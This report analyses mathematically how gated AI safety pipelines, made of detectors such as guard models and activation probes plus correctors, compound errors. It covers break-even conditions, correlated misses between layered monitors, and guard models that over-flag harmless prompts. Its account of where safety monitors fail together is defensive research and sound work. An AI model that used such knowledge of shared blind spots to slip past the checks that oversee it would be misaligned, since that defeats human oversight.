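# Error compounding in gated pipelines of safety detectors and correctors

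## What a gated safety pipeline is and how its parts are scored

A gated safety pipeline is software that checks the outputs of an AI system and changes only those that fail the check. It has at least two stages, a gate and a corrector. The gate is a detector that classifies every output and flags the ones that fail. The corrector rewrites, regenerates, blocks or replaces the flagged outputs, and the rest go to the user unchanged. Developers use these pipelines because language models still produce false and harmful text after training, and because correcting every output is slow and expensive. In this report, a faulty item is a harmful or wrong output, and a sound item is any other output.

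Suppose a chemist asks a language model for the molecular formula of the antibiotic ampicillin, and the model drafts an answer with one hydrogen atom too few. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built for such errors. A program extracts the compound's name and formula from the draft and looks the compound up in PubChem, a public chemical database. The two formulas differ, so the gate flags the claim. The corrector then adds the database's formula to the model's instructions and has the model rewrite only that claim, and the chemist reads the corrected answer.

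The gate caught that faulty draft, but it can also miss one. When Polat and colleagues ran their pipeline on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the model had a formula error rate of 50%, and the pipeline did not change that rate. The model wrote its formulas with subscript characters that the extraction program could not parse, so the pipeline had almost nothing to check or flag.

A checker passes most sound drafts but wrongly flags some. In the same study, a simple version of the checker marked 116 answers about band gaps, an electrical property of solids, as errors, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the reference table held values from a computational method that underestimates band gaps by one to two electronvolts. A corrector acting on those flags would have replaced right answers with worse ones. Unlike a missed fault, a damaged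 sound answer leaves the user worse off than having no pipeline, because the pipeline introduced the fault.

### Scores for the gate and the corrector

One table of counts is enough to define the gate's scores. It sorts 10,000 independently checked answers by whether they were true or false and how the gate handled them. The numbers are invented and round.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
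| Faulty | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sound | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The base rate, e0, is the share of items that are faulty before the pipeline acts (1,000 of 10,000, or 10%). Recall, r_d, is the share of faulty items that the gate flags (800 of 1,000, or 80%). The false-positive rate, φ, is the share of sound items that the gate flags (450 of 9,000, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty (800 of 1,250, or 64%).

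Papers do not always use the same denominators for these scores. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a study of language-model agents that pass work down a line to produce a report, gives its gate a false positive rate of 0.4%, based on one mistaken intervention in 266. But 266 is the number of times the gate intervened, so in this report's terms, the result is a precision of 99.6%. It does not show what share of the sound items the gate disturbed.

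Precision also behaves differently from the other two scores when faults become rare. Keep the same gate, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and change only the base rate in a batch of 10,000:

| Base rate | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The gate is no worse in the last row than in the first. There are just far more sound items for it to be wrong about. In symbols:

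precision = e0 · r_d / (e0 · r_d + (1 − e0) · φ)

When e0 is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision is low. To restore precision to 50% at a base rate of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%. In the last row, over 98% of the answers sent to the corrector needed no correction, and it can damage any of them.

A model's base rate and its gate's false-positive rate both vary with the inputs. Polat and colleagues found no formula errors on well-known compounds but a 58% error rate on recently reported ones, so the base rate depends heavily on what users ask. The false-positive rate depends on which sound items a tester chooses. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) ran several public guard models on two sets of harmless prompts that seem harmful. OpenAI's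 gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged 17.8% of one set and 90.5% of the other. The researchers' company is promoting a rival guard, which is a reason for care in ranking the products, but the gap between the two sets for a single guard is too wide to blame on that interest.

Most gates produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the gate is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of Google's language model as it processes a prompt. If the probe's score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a safeguard instead of continuing with the answer. Lowering the threshold raises both recall, the share of faulty items caught, and the false-positive rate, the share of sound items flagged, so the two figures describe the same gate only if they were measured at the same threshold.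 Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary, harmless traffic.

The corrector has two scores. The repair rate, r_p, is the share of flagged faulty items that it makes sound. If it fixes 720 of the 800 in the first table, the repair rate is 90%. The break rate, ρ, is the share of flagged sound items that it damages. If it damages 45 of 450, the break rate is 10%. The residual error rate, e1, is the share of items that are faulty or damaged after the whole pipeline has run, which is the error rate the user experiences.

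*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorts corrections into six classes instead of just fixed and unfixed: the claim comes out correct, survives in a weaker and more defensible form, becomes wrong through rewriting, is kept by the model despite the flag, still fails the check when the permitted attempts run out, or has different outcomes in different runs. Anyone reporting a repair rate has to decide whether weakened claims count as repairs, and counting them can raise the rate considerably.

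### Arranging several detectors

Many systems have more than one detector, and there are two basic ways to combine their results. In an escalation chain, the system acts on an item only if every stage flags it. With redundant layers, the system acts if any one layer flags the item.

*MAM-AI* (2026), which presents a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, uses a chain to measure hallucinations in stored answers. The first stage, a detector called Lynx-70B, catches almost all of them, but only 36% to 57% of its flags are correct because it also flags refusals and incomplete answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 then re-reads every flagged answer and keeps only those that contradict the source or add something unsupported. This removes many false flags, but it cannot recover a hallucination that Lynx missed, because GPT-5 never receives that answer. A chain's recall is at most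 that of its weakest stage, and it is lower still if the stages err independently, because their recalls multiply.

Redundant layers can raise both recall and the false-positive rate. Together, their recall is at least that of the best layer, and their false-positive rate is at least that of the worst. It is hard to predict how much an extra layer will add. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, gates stood at three handovers between agents, and an error stopped at any of them counted as caught. The first gate alone caught 75.4% of the hallucinations, and all three together caught 76.9%.

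Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to classify. With about 8% of prompts going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Kinds of corrector

The simplest correction is refusal, in which the system withholds the flagged answer and tells the user that it cannot help. Refusal repairs nearly every harmful answer, in the sense that no harm reaches the user. Its break rate depends on what counts as damage. The rate is 100% if withholding a good answer counts and zero if only false or harmful text counts, so two teams running identical software can report opposite figures.

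When the output is a label, the corrector can replace it with a safer label. A medical triage system might change every flagged case from "routine" to "urgent". This correction always executes, but it mislabels every routine case that the gate flags by mistake.

Rewriting a flagged answer tries to keep its useful content. In *PolicyMem* (2026), the rewriting model receives the user's question, the flagged answer and a plain-language statement of the policies the answer seems to violate. The original detector then checks the new version. If the answer still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the system returns a refusal. Because the same detector flags the answer and approves the rewrite, a violation it cannot recognize can pass both checks. *RAIL Guard* (2026) uses a separate safety-tuned model to rewrite the answer and gives it the reasons for the low score, unlike systems that only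 block an answer and try again.

A rewrite can satisfy a detector and still be useless. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a guard that locates the words responsible for a flag so that a system can edit only those. In one example, the prompt "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe", which is safe but is a different request. The experiment scored rewrites by whether another guard model classified them as safe, so this kind of edit would get full marks.

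Regeneration with a retrieved fact, as in the ampicillin example, suits errors whose correct answer can be looked up. Polat and colleagues report that once their gate flagged an error and supplied the reference value, the model produced a correct claim 80% to 97% of the time, depending on the property. The method needs a trustworthy source for each kind of claim, and such sources exist for chemistry but not for most conversation.

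The choice of corrector changes the output even when the gate stays the same. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three correctors on answers that a model had written from retrieved documents. All three received the same 3,014 claims, which one verifier had flagged out of 7,926. Deleting every flagged claim left 62.0% of the claims. Substituting text from the source documents where possible kept 766 more, leaving 71.6%. The third corrector used a model to rewrite flagged claims. It proposed 1,686 new versions, of which 913 passed a final check. With 459 source substitutions as a fallback, it left 79.3%. A corrector that keeps more claims may also keep more wrong ones, so retention alone is not enough to determine which of the three is best.

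### Two older designs

The idea of passing items through a sequence of detectors comes from computer vision. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) wanted to find faces in pictures quickly enough for live video. Their detector slid a small window across each image at many sizes and classified every position as face or background. The test images held 507 faces and about 75 million windows, nearly all of them background. To save computation, they built a cascade, a sequence of classifiers in which a fast one decides which items reach a slower one. If any of the 38 stages classified a window as background, the detector stopped processing it. Their example of a good first stage makes two brightness comparisons in about 60 processor instructions. With its threshold set low, it kept every face in the validation set and rejected 60% of the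 background. The full cascade contained 6,061 features but evaluated only about ten per window on average, and it ran roughly 15 times faster than the fastest earlier detector.

In the terms above, this is an escalation chain with faces in place of faulty items. Viola and Jones observe in another paper on the method, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, that learning algorithms are typically aimed at low error rather than extremely high detection rates. The assembled detector still missed faces, finding 76.1% of them when its settings allowed 10 false detections across the test set and 93.9% when they allowed 167.

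A reject option lets a classifier withhold a verdict at a fixed penalty. The idea began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered characters that worn printing or noisy equipment had made hard to recognise. Chow looked for the decision rule with the lowest expected loss or, alternatively, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. A 1970 paper gave what is now called Chow's rule, under which the classifier abstains when the most probable answer is not probable enough to justify the risk. In the examples that *Learning with Rejection* gives, an extra medical test or a call routed to a human representative often costs less than a wrong guess. Handing a case to another model or a person in this way is called deferral.

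Research on detection cascades and multi-stage reject classifiers supplies useful mathematics, but neither was developed to establish how safe a composed system is. *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón, 2012) compares the two. Designers of detection cascades trade missed detections against computation, while designers of multi-stage reject classifiers trade classification errors against the number of cases that need a further, more expensive measurement. In both, the later stages classify an item without changing it. They can't repair or damage the item, so the theory didn't need a repair rate or a break rate.

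The reject option is also limited because its standard framework, as described in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), assigns the same penalty to every deferral, regardless of what happens to the item afterwards. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) calls this approach "inherently nonadaptive" and argues that a decision to reject should also depend on the expertise and weaknesses of the decision-maker who takes over. In a safety pipeline, the corrector takes over, and no single penalty reflects all its possible effects. Flagging a faulty answer helps only if the corrector repairs it, while flagging a sound answer may have no effect or may ruin it.

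The people who assemble a pipeline usually have scores for its parts, often from separate tests by separate teams. A pipeline can produce mediocre results even when one part scores excellently. The gate in *The Hallucination Snowball* was almost never wrong when it intervened, yet 44 of the 140 finished reports still contained a hallucination, partly because later agents failed to carry its corrections through. What can we infer about a pipeline's residual error rate from the base rate, the gate's recall and false-positive rate, and the corrector's repair and break rates?

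## Writing the error equation of the whole pipeline

The five rates determine the residual error rate exactly, as long as each is measured on the items that reach its stage. We calculate the residual error rate by following every item through the pipeline and adding up those that come out faulty or damaged. An escalation chain without a corrector is the easiest case to start with, since its stages can only flag items or let them through.

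### Multiplying rates along a chain

Suppose 1,000 faulty items enter a chain of two detectors. The first flags 900, and only those 900 reach the second, which flags 720 of them. The chain has caught 720 of 1,000, so its recall is 72%. That is the first detector's recall of 90% multiplied by the second's recall of 80% on the items it received. The same arithmetic works for sound items and for longer chains:

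total recall = r1 · r2 · … · rK

total false-positive rate = φ1 · φ2 · … · φK

Each stage's rates cover only the items that all earlier stages flagged. Viola and Jones, who give the product rule for their face detector, define the rates this way, on the examples that "get through to" each stage. The rule then holds for any chain. People often multiply rates from separate tests of each stage instead, which is valid only if the stages err independently.

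Viola and Jones illustrate the rule with ten stages, each of which keeps 99% of the faces and wrongly accepts 30% of the background. In a safety pipeline with the same rates, the totals would change with the number of stages as follows:

| Stages | Recall | False alarms per million sound items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 300,000 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 2,430 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 6 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 0.00003 |

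False alarms fall quickly because each stage removes 70% of those that remain. Misses accumulate because no later stage can recover them. If each stage loses 1% of the faulty items it receives, ten stages together lose nearly 10%. To keep 90% over 38 stages, the number in the finished face detector, each stage would have to keep about 99.7% of those it receives.

A small gain in per-stage recall can therefore offset the recall lost by adding several more stages. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) gives the example of 15 stages, each with 99.5% recall and a 50% false-positive rate. That chain keeps about 93% of the faces, more than the ten-stage chain does, and accepts about 30 background windows in a million.

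Equal rates at every stage are a simplification. The sound items that survive the early stages are the ones that look most like faults, so they are harder for later stages to tell apart from faults. Viola and Jones observe that deeper stages have higher false-positive rates at the same recall. When they trained their detector, they used the product rule to set a target for each stage, then ran the whole cascade built so far on a validation set after each change. They kept adding stages until the measured false-positive rate met the overall target.

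The rule for false positives also assumes that all stages classify the same unit. In *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy* (2025), the first stage scans coarse blocks of a three-dimensional image, and the second scans the eight finer blocks inside each flagged one. An empty fine block inside a coarse block that contains a target passes the first stage at that stage's recall rate, which is much higher than its false-positive rate. A chat system would have the same problem if its first gate classified whole conversations and its second classified single messages. If the first gate had 90% recall and both had a 5% false-positive rate, the chain would flag 0.25% of harmless messages in harmless conversations, but 4.5% of harmless messages in harmful ones.

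With redundant layers, the misses multiply and the false alarms accumulate. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, analyse systems that identify people by voice. A gate rejects recordings and synthetic speech, and a second detector rejects anyone whose voice doesn't match the account. A fake voice gets in only if both detectors accept it, while a genuine customer is locked out if either one rejects. Kinnunen and colleagues treat the two decisions as independent. On that assumption, two detectors with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate give these totals:

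| Arrangement | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80% | 5% |
| Escalation chain of two | 64% | 0.25% |
| Two redundant layers | 96% | 9.75% |

### From the gate to the finished output

A corrector adds further outcomes, because a flagged item can come out better, worse or no different. Take a pipeline that processes one million items, of which 1,000 are faulty. Its gate has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Its corrector repairs 90% of the faulty items it receives and damages 5% of the sound ones. Every item then takes one of six paths:

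| Item at the start | Gate | Corrector | Share of all items | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Passes it | None | e0 · (1 − r_d) | 50 |
| Faulty | Flags it | Repairs it | e0 · r_d · r_p | 855 |
| Faulty | Flags it | Fails | e0 · r_d · (1 − r_p) | 95 |
| Sound | Passes it | None | (1 − e0) · (1 − φ) | 989,010 |
| Sound | Flags it | Leaves it sound | (1 − e0) · φ · (1 − ρ) | 9,490 |
| Sound | Flags it | Damages it | (1 − e0) · φ · ρ | 500 |

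Three of these paths end badly. The 50 faulty items that the gate missed and the 95 that the corrector failed to repair make 145, and their two shares add up to e0 · (1 − r_d · r_p). The damaged items are the third group. Together they give the identity that Polat and colleagues derive for gated correction:

e1 = e0 · (1 − r_d · r_p) + (1 − e0) · φ · ρ

In the example, the pipeline lowers the error rate from 1,000 in a million to e1 = 645 in a million, a reduction of about 36%. Multiplying the recall by the repair rate (95% × 90%) gives a reduction of 85.5%, but that leaves out the sound outputs that the pipeline makes bad. These account for more than three quarters of the bad outputs that remain at the end.

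The identity follows from counting, so it holds regardless of why the gate or the corrector fails, provided that unflagged items stay unchanged and every item ends up in one of the two classes. Polat and colleagues met the second condition by excluding cases in which the model gave no checkable answer before or after correction. A safety team can't exclude refusals as easily and may have to add a separate term for them. The repair and break rates must also be measured on the items that the gate flags. A corrector's score on randomly chosen sound answers can't be used for ρ, because wrongly flagged answers aren't representative of sound answers in general.

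Polat and colleagues put their measured rates for molecular formulas into the equation, leaving out the damage term as negligible, and got an error rate of 4.5%, compared with an observed rate of about 4%. The two rates would have to agree if all the inputs came from the same claims. A gap like this one comes from rounding or from rates that describe slightly different sets of claims. A larger gap in another system would be a reason to check where each rate came from.

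A coarser version of the equation covers systems that have no separate gate. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses two rates, the share of wrong answers that a step corrects and the share of right answers that it corrupts. For a gated pipeline, these are r_d · r_p and φ · ρ. In one test, the language model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after receiving a worked solution from another model, Mistral. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and corrupted 10 of its 173 right ones.

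Error rates from before and after a correction step give only the net change, not how many wrong answers the step corrected or how many right ones it spoiled. Reitich takes a published result in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right at first and 183 after trying to correct itself. The model may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of each item's status before and after the step. Finding out whether the gate or the corrector is at fault also requires recording the gate's verdicts, because many combinations of recall and repair rate have the same product.

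### When a pipeline does more damage than repair

A pipeline lowers the error rate if it repairs more items than it damages, that is, if e0 · r_d · r_p is greater than (1 − e0) · φ · ρ. Dividing both sides gives the break-even condition:

e0 / (1 − e0) > φ · ρ / (r_d · r_p)

The left side is the number of faulty items per sound item. The right side is the chance of damaging a sound item divided by the chance of repairing a faulty one. In the running example, the left side is about 0.0010 and the right side about 0.0006, so the pipeline helps, but the left side is less than twice the right.

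The false-positive rate can easily use up that margin. The next table changes φ and keeps everything else the same:

| False-positive rate | Sound items flagged | Sound items damaged | Still faulty | All bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 50 | 145 | 195 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 500 | 145 | 645 |
| 1.7% | 16,983 | 849 | 145 | 994 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 2,498 | 145 | 2,643 |

Without the pipeline, there would be 1,000 bad outputs. With it, there are more than 1,000 if the gate's false-positive rate is above about 1.7%, even though the gate still catches 95% of the faults. At a false-positive rate of 5%, which might look respectable on a balanced test set, there are more than 2,500.

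A better model can also push a pipeline past the break-even point. Suppose the developers retrain the model and halve its faults to 500 in a million. The same gate and corrector now repair about 428 items and damage 500. Their scores are as good as before, but users would be better off without the pipeline. If the model makes no errors, the pipeline can only do damage. Two of the models that Polat and colleagues tested first answered all 35 questions about physical constants correctly, but had only 34 and 33 right after gated correction.

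*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect: when a model is usually right, a small rate of harm can cancel a much larger rate of recovery. By Reitich's figures, at a starting accuracy of 75%, a step improves accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The factor rises to 19 at 95% and to 999 at the running example's 99.9%, where even a pipeline that repaired every fault would do net harm if it damaged more than about one sound item in a thousand.

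A team that already has a sample of flagged items can check more quickly whether its pipeline breaks even. Polat and colleagues rewrite the damage term using the gate's precision, which shows that the pipeline breaks even when precision equals ρ / (ρ + r_p). With a break rate ρ of 5% and a repair rate r_p of 90%, the minimum precision is 5.3%, and the gate in the example has 8.7%. That is very low, but it is enough when the corrector rarely damages the items it receives.

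The equation describes a batch whose counts are already known. Using it to predict the next batch assumes that the rates will stay the same, and they may not if the mix of items changes. Reitich estimated correction and corruption rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When they all came from one level, the average error grew to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. A pipeline that handles several kinds of request should therefore have an equation for each, with the results weighted by each kind's share of current traffic.

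The rates also depend on what the corrector receives along with the item. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also received material from another model. The extra material more than tripled the break rate. It might also help to repair faulty programs, but the experiment didn't measure that.

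### Separate costs for missed harm and damage

The break-even condition weights damaging a sound item and missing a fault equally. This is reasonable when the damage turns a right answer into a wrong one of the same kind. It is usually unsuitable for a pipeline that refuses, because a needless refusal of a cooking question wastes a minute of the user's time, while working instructions for a poison may lead to someone's death.

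Let C_h be the cost of a faulty item that reaches the user and C_d the cost of a damaged one. The expected cost per item is then

C_h · e0 · (1 − r_d · r_p) + C_d · (1 − e0) · φ · ρ

and the pipeline is better than none if

e0 / (1 − e0) > (C_d / C_h) · φ · ρ / (r_d · r_p)

If a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a damaged answer, the highest acceptable false-positive rate in the running example rises from 1.7% to about 34%. A builder should choose this ratio before seeing the results, because some ratio will justify almost any gate.

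How bad each kind of error is also affects the choice of corrector. Suppose the pipeline refuses every flagged request instead of rewriting the answer. It stops all 950 faulty answers that the gate flags, but it also withholds 9,990 good ones. This is better than doing nothing if one harmful answer is worse than about 10.5 needless refusals. Whether it is better than rewriting depends on how bad the 500 answers the rewriter damages become. If they become useless but harmless, each about as bad as a refusal, then refusing is better only when a harmful answer is worse than about 100 refusals. If they become as harmful as the faults the pipeline is meant to stop, the threshold drops to about 17. A single break rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps to record useless and harmful rewrites separately and weight each by how bad it is.

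Speaker recognition has used cost equations of this kind for decades. In the plan for its 2024 evaluation of such systems, NIST (2024), the US standards institute, multiplies the rate of missed speakers and the rate of false alarms by their costs and by how often each kind of case is expected. It then divides the sum by the cost of the best system that ignores its input and always gives the same answer. The same division works for a safety pipeline. When faults are rare, the cheapest policy that ignores the input is normally to release everything unchanged, which gives

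relative cost = (1 − r_d · r_p) + β · φ · ρ

where β = (C_d / C_h) · (1 − e0) / e0

A relative cost above 1 means the pipeline is worse than no pipeline. With equal costs, β in the running example is 999 and the relative cost is 0.645. If missed harm is 20 times as costly, β is about 50 and the relative cost falls to 0.17. NIST sets the two costs equal, scores each system at assumed base rates of 1% and 0.5% (β = 99 and 199), and averages the results. Scoring a safety pipeline at more than one base rate would show whether it works only when faults are common.

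Kinnunen and colleagues assign costs to the decisions of the whole system, whereas an earlier version of their measure assigned separate costs to each detector. Under the later version, a fake voice that gets past the gate costs nothing if the second detector rejects it, because the bank loses no money. They also give each kind of impostor its own frequency and cost, since casual impostors and people using synthetic voices get past the detectors at different rates. A safety pipeline that must stop both dangerous instructions and small factual slips likewise needs a separate base rate, recall, repair rate and cost for each. Otherwise, excellent results on frequent, trivial faults can hide poor results on rare, serious ones.

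The less expensive error can add more to the total cost if it happens often enough. Kinnunen and colleagues describe a bank that expects 99% of its login attempts to come from genuine customers. Turning away a customer costs the bank less than letting in a thief, but it can happen so much more often that it costs more overall.

### Repeating the check

Many systems recheck a corrected answer and send it back to the corrector if it fails. The benefit of further rounds depends on whether the gate's verdict on the same item can change.

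Suppose it can't. After the first round of the running example, 145 faulty items remain, 95 that the corrector failed to repair and 50 that the gate missed. In the second round, the gate flags the 95 again and the corrector repairs 90% of them, which leaves about 60 faulty items in all. A third round leaves 51. The total never goes below 50, because the missed items pass every time. After n rounds, the share of all items that were faulty at the start and still are is

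e0 · [1 − r_d · (1 − (1 − r_p)^n)]

This is the optimistic case for the corrector, because it assumes that items that failed the first attempt are no harder to repair than the rest.

Further rounds may also harm the sound items that the gate wrongly flagged. If their rewritten versions pass the second check, the number damaged stays at 500. But a gate that wrongly flags a harmless topic may flag every harmless answer about it, and then each round carries another 5% risk of damaging the same answers. Unless a later round repairs some of the damage, the number of damaged answers grows to about 974 after two rounds and 1,425 after three. The second round removes about 86 faults but damages about 475 more answers, so the total number of bad outputs, including the remaining faults, rises from 645 after the first round to 1,034 after the second, compared with 1,000 with no pipeline.

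If the gate instead makes a new, independent decision in every round, it can catch items it missed earlier. The number of original faults remaining falls from 145 to about 21 and then 3. The gate also produces new false alarms, so the number of sound items flagged at least once rises from 9,990 to about 19,900 and then 29,700.

We can follow the total in this case by using the residual error rate from one round as the base rate for the next. This treats damaged items as ordinary faults, which the gate can catch and the corrector can repair. The total goes from 645 bad outputs in a million to 593, then 586, and settles at about 584. This is also the break-even base rate, at which each round creates as many errors as it removes. Starting with fewer faults doesn't help in the long run, since a model with only 100 faults in a million would also end up at about 584.

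Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same limit for models that repeatedly revise their own answers. If U is the limit, then

accuracy after t rounds = U − α^t · (U − starting accuracy)

In a gated pipeline, U is r_d · r_p / (r_d · r_p + φ · ρ), and α is 1 − r_d · r_p − φ · ρ. The running example has an α of about 0.14, so each round covers roughly 86% of the remaining distance to the limit. Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round, and the resulting predicted curve closely matched five rounds of actual revision across eight models and eight datasets. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still converged on the same value.

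Their models received the question again in each round, with no separate gate, and the formula assumes that the average rates stay constant. A gate that gives an item the same verdict every round breaks that assumption. In the running example, its recall falls from 95% in the first round to 66% in the second and 16% in the third, because the faults it always misses make up a growing share of those that remain.

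Chaining two different correction steps raises a similar difficulty, because the calculation treats all items that are faulty after the first step alike, whatever happened to them earlier. Reitich tested this with a sequence in which Mistral revised its answers with help from Llama 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 then checked and corrected the results. The rates were first estimated on other problems of the same kinds, pooled together. Multiplying these rates gave a final accuracy that was wrong by 12 percentage points for pairs of linear equations and 11 for the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each kind of problem reduced these errors to about 2 and 6 points.

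A real gate's repeated verdicts on the same text probably fall between fixed and independent. A rule-based checker gives the same verdict every time, but a language model may not, even with its randomness set to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge the same answers ten times each. Verdicts flipped between runs at rates from 0.13% to nearly 10%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. These judges were comparing answers to rank models, so a safety gate may have different rates, but the pattern suggests that repeating a check mostly changes verdicts on close calls. If five of the 50 missed items in the running example are close calls and the gate is consistently wrong about the other 45, more rounds with the same gate will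 eventually catch the five. Catching any of the 45 requires a different gate that doesn't miss the same items.

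## Checking whether the stages fail on the same cases

A second gate is useful only if it catches faults that the first one misses, and testing each gate separately can't show whether it does. Suppose two gates run as redundant layers, and one catches 95% of faulty items while the other catches 90%. Multiplying their miss rates (5% × 10%) gives an estimate that 0.5% of the faults will get past both. That is correct if the second gate misses 10% of the faults that the first one misses, the same as its overall miss rate. If both gates have trouble with the same indirectly worded threats, more will get through.

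Conditional dependence is the tendency of two stages to err on the same items, considered separately for faulty and sound items. Any two competent gates agree on most items, because both flag most faults and pass most sound answers, and that agreement is harmless. Dependence becomes a problem when, among faulty items alone, a miss by one gate makes a miss by the other more likely. False alarms can coincide among sound items in the same way, and two gates may share one kind of error without sharing the other.

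### The joint rate and its limits

Let m1 and m2 be the two gates' miss rates, each equal to one minus the gate's recall. Then

share of faulty items missed by both = m1 · m2 + c

where c is the covariance of the two gates' errors, the gap between the true joint rate and the product. It is zero if the gates err independently, positive if they tend to miss the same items, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The same c appears in the recall of an escalation chain:

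share of faulty items caught by both = r1 · r2 + c

Shared misses therefore hurt redundant layers and slightly help a chain.

Even if nobody has measured c, the joint rate has limits. Two gates can't both miss more items than the better one misses alone, and if their miss rates add up to more than 100%, some items must escape both:

max(0, m1 + m2 − 1) ≤ share missed by both ≤ min(m1, m2)

In a million items with 1,000 faults, as in the running example, the first gate misses 50 faults and the second misses 100. Let their false-positive rates be 1% and 2%. The limits are then as follows:

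| | Lowest possible | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items caught by a chain | 850 | 855 | 900 |
| Faulty items missed by redundant layers | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound items flagged by a chain | 0 | 200 | 9,990 |
| Sound items flagged by redundant layers | 19,980 | 29,770 | 29,970 |

Dependence among faulty items hardly matters for the chain, because its recall stays between 85% and 90%. It matters more for redundant layers, which might catch every fault or might miss as many as 50, where independence predicts 5 misses. If they miss 50, the second gate has caught nothing that the first one missed.

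The reverse is true for false alarms. Redundant layers flag at most 200 more sound items than independence predicts, but a chain could flag 50 times as many as predicted. The chain's precision would be about 81% if the false alarms were independent and about 8% if every sound item that set off the first gate also set off the second. Harmless prompts that seem dangerous are likely to set off both gates.

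*SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered guardrails, proves the upper bound on joint misses and calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". It warns that layers fail together when they share training data, infrastructure, a base model or a list of prohibited topics.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends acting on either flag when two monitors miss different faults, and requiring both flags when their false alarms fall on different items. The table supports this advice, but the paper's own experiment is weak evidence for requiring both flags. It paired a monitor that reads a language model's internal features with a hand-written sentence parser. Requiring both to flag produced no false alarms, but the parser raised none on its own, so the pair couldn't have raised any.

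The corrector affects how much this matters. In the running example, the first gate alone left 645 bad outputs in a million. If the repair and break rates stay the same, a chain of both gates leaves about 240 when their errors are independent, and about 730 when every false alarm of the first gate also triggers the second. Redundant layers leave about 1,590, nearly all sound answers that the corrector damaged. Even when the dependence between their errors is most favourable, they leave about 1,100, which is worse than having no pipeline.

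Redundancy makes more sense when a missed harm is much worse than a damaged answer. If it is 100 times as bad, the first gate alone produces a total loss equivalent to 150 missed harms. With redundant layers, the loss is about 119 if their errors are independent, but about 160 if the second gate misses everything the first one misses. Whether the second layer is worth having therefore depends on the covariance of their errors.

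### Programs written separately that failed together

Builders of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system takes the majority result. The case for the method rests on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, when two-version systems were already in use in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and on Swedish railways.

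Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

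Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Some pairs reached the upper bound on shared failures. For example, one program failed on 71 cases, and a program from the other university failed on all 71. The second program had 427 failures in total, so if the two were independent, they would be expected to share only 0.03 failures.

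Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to subtle misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result when a computer rounds. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

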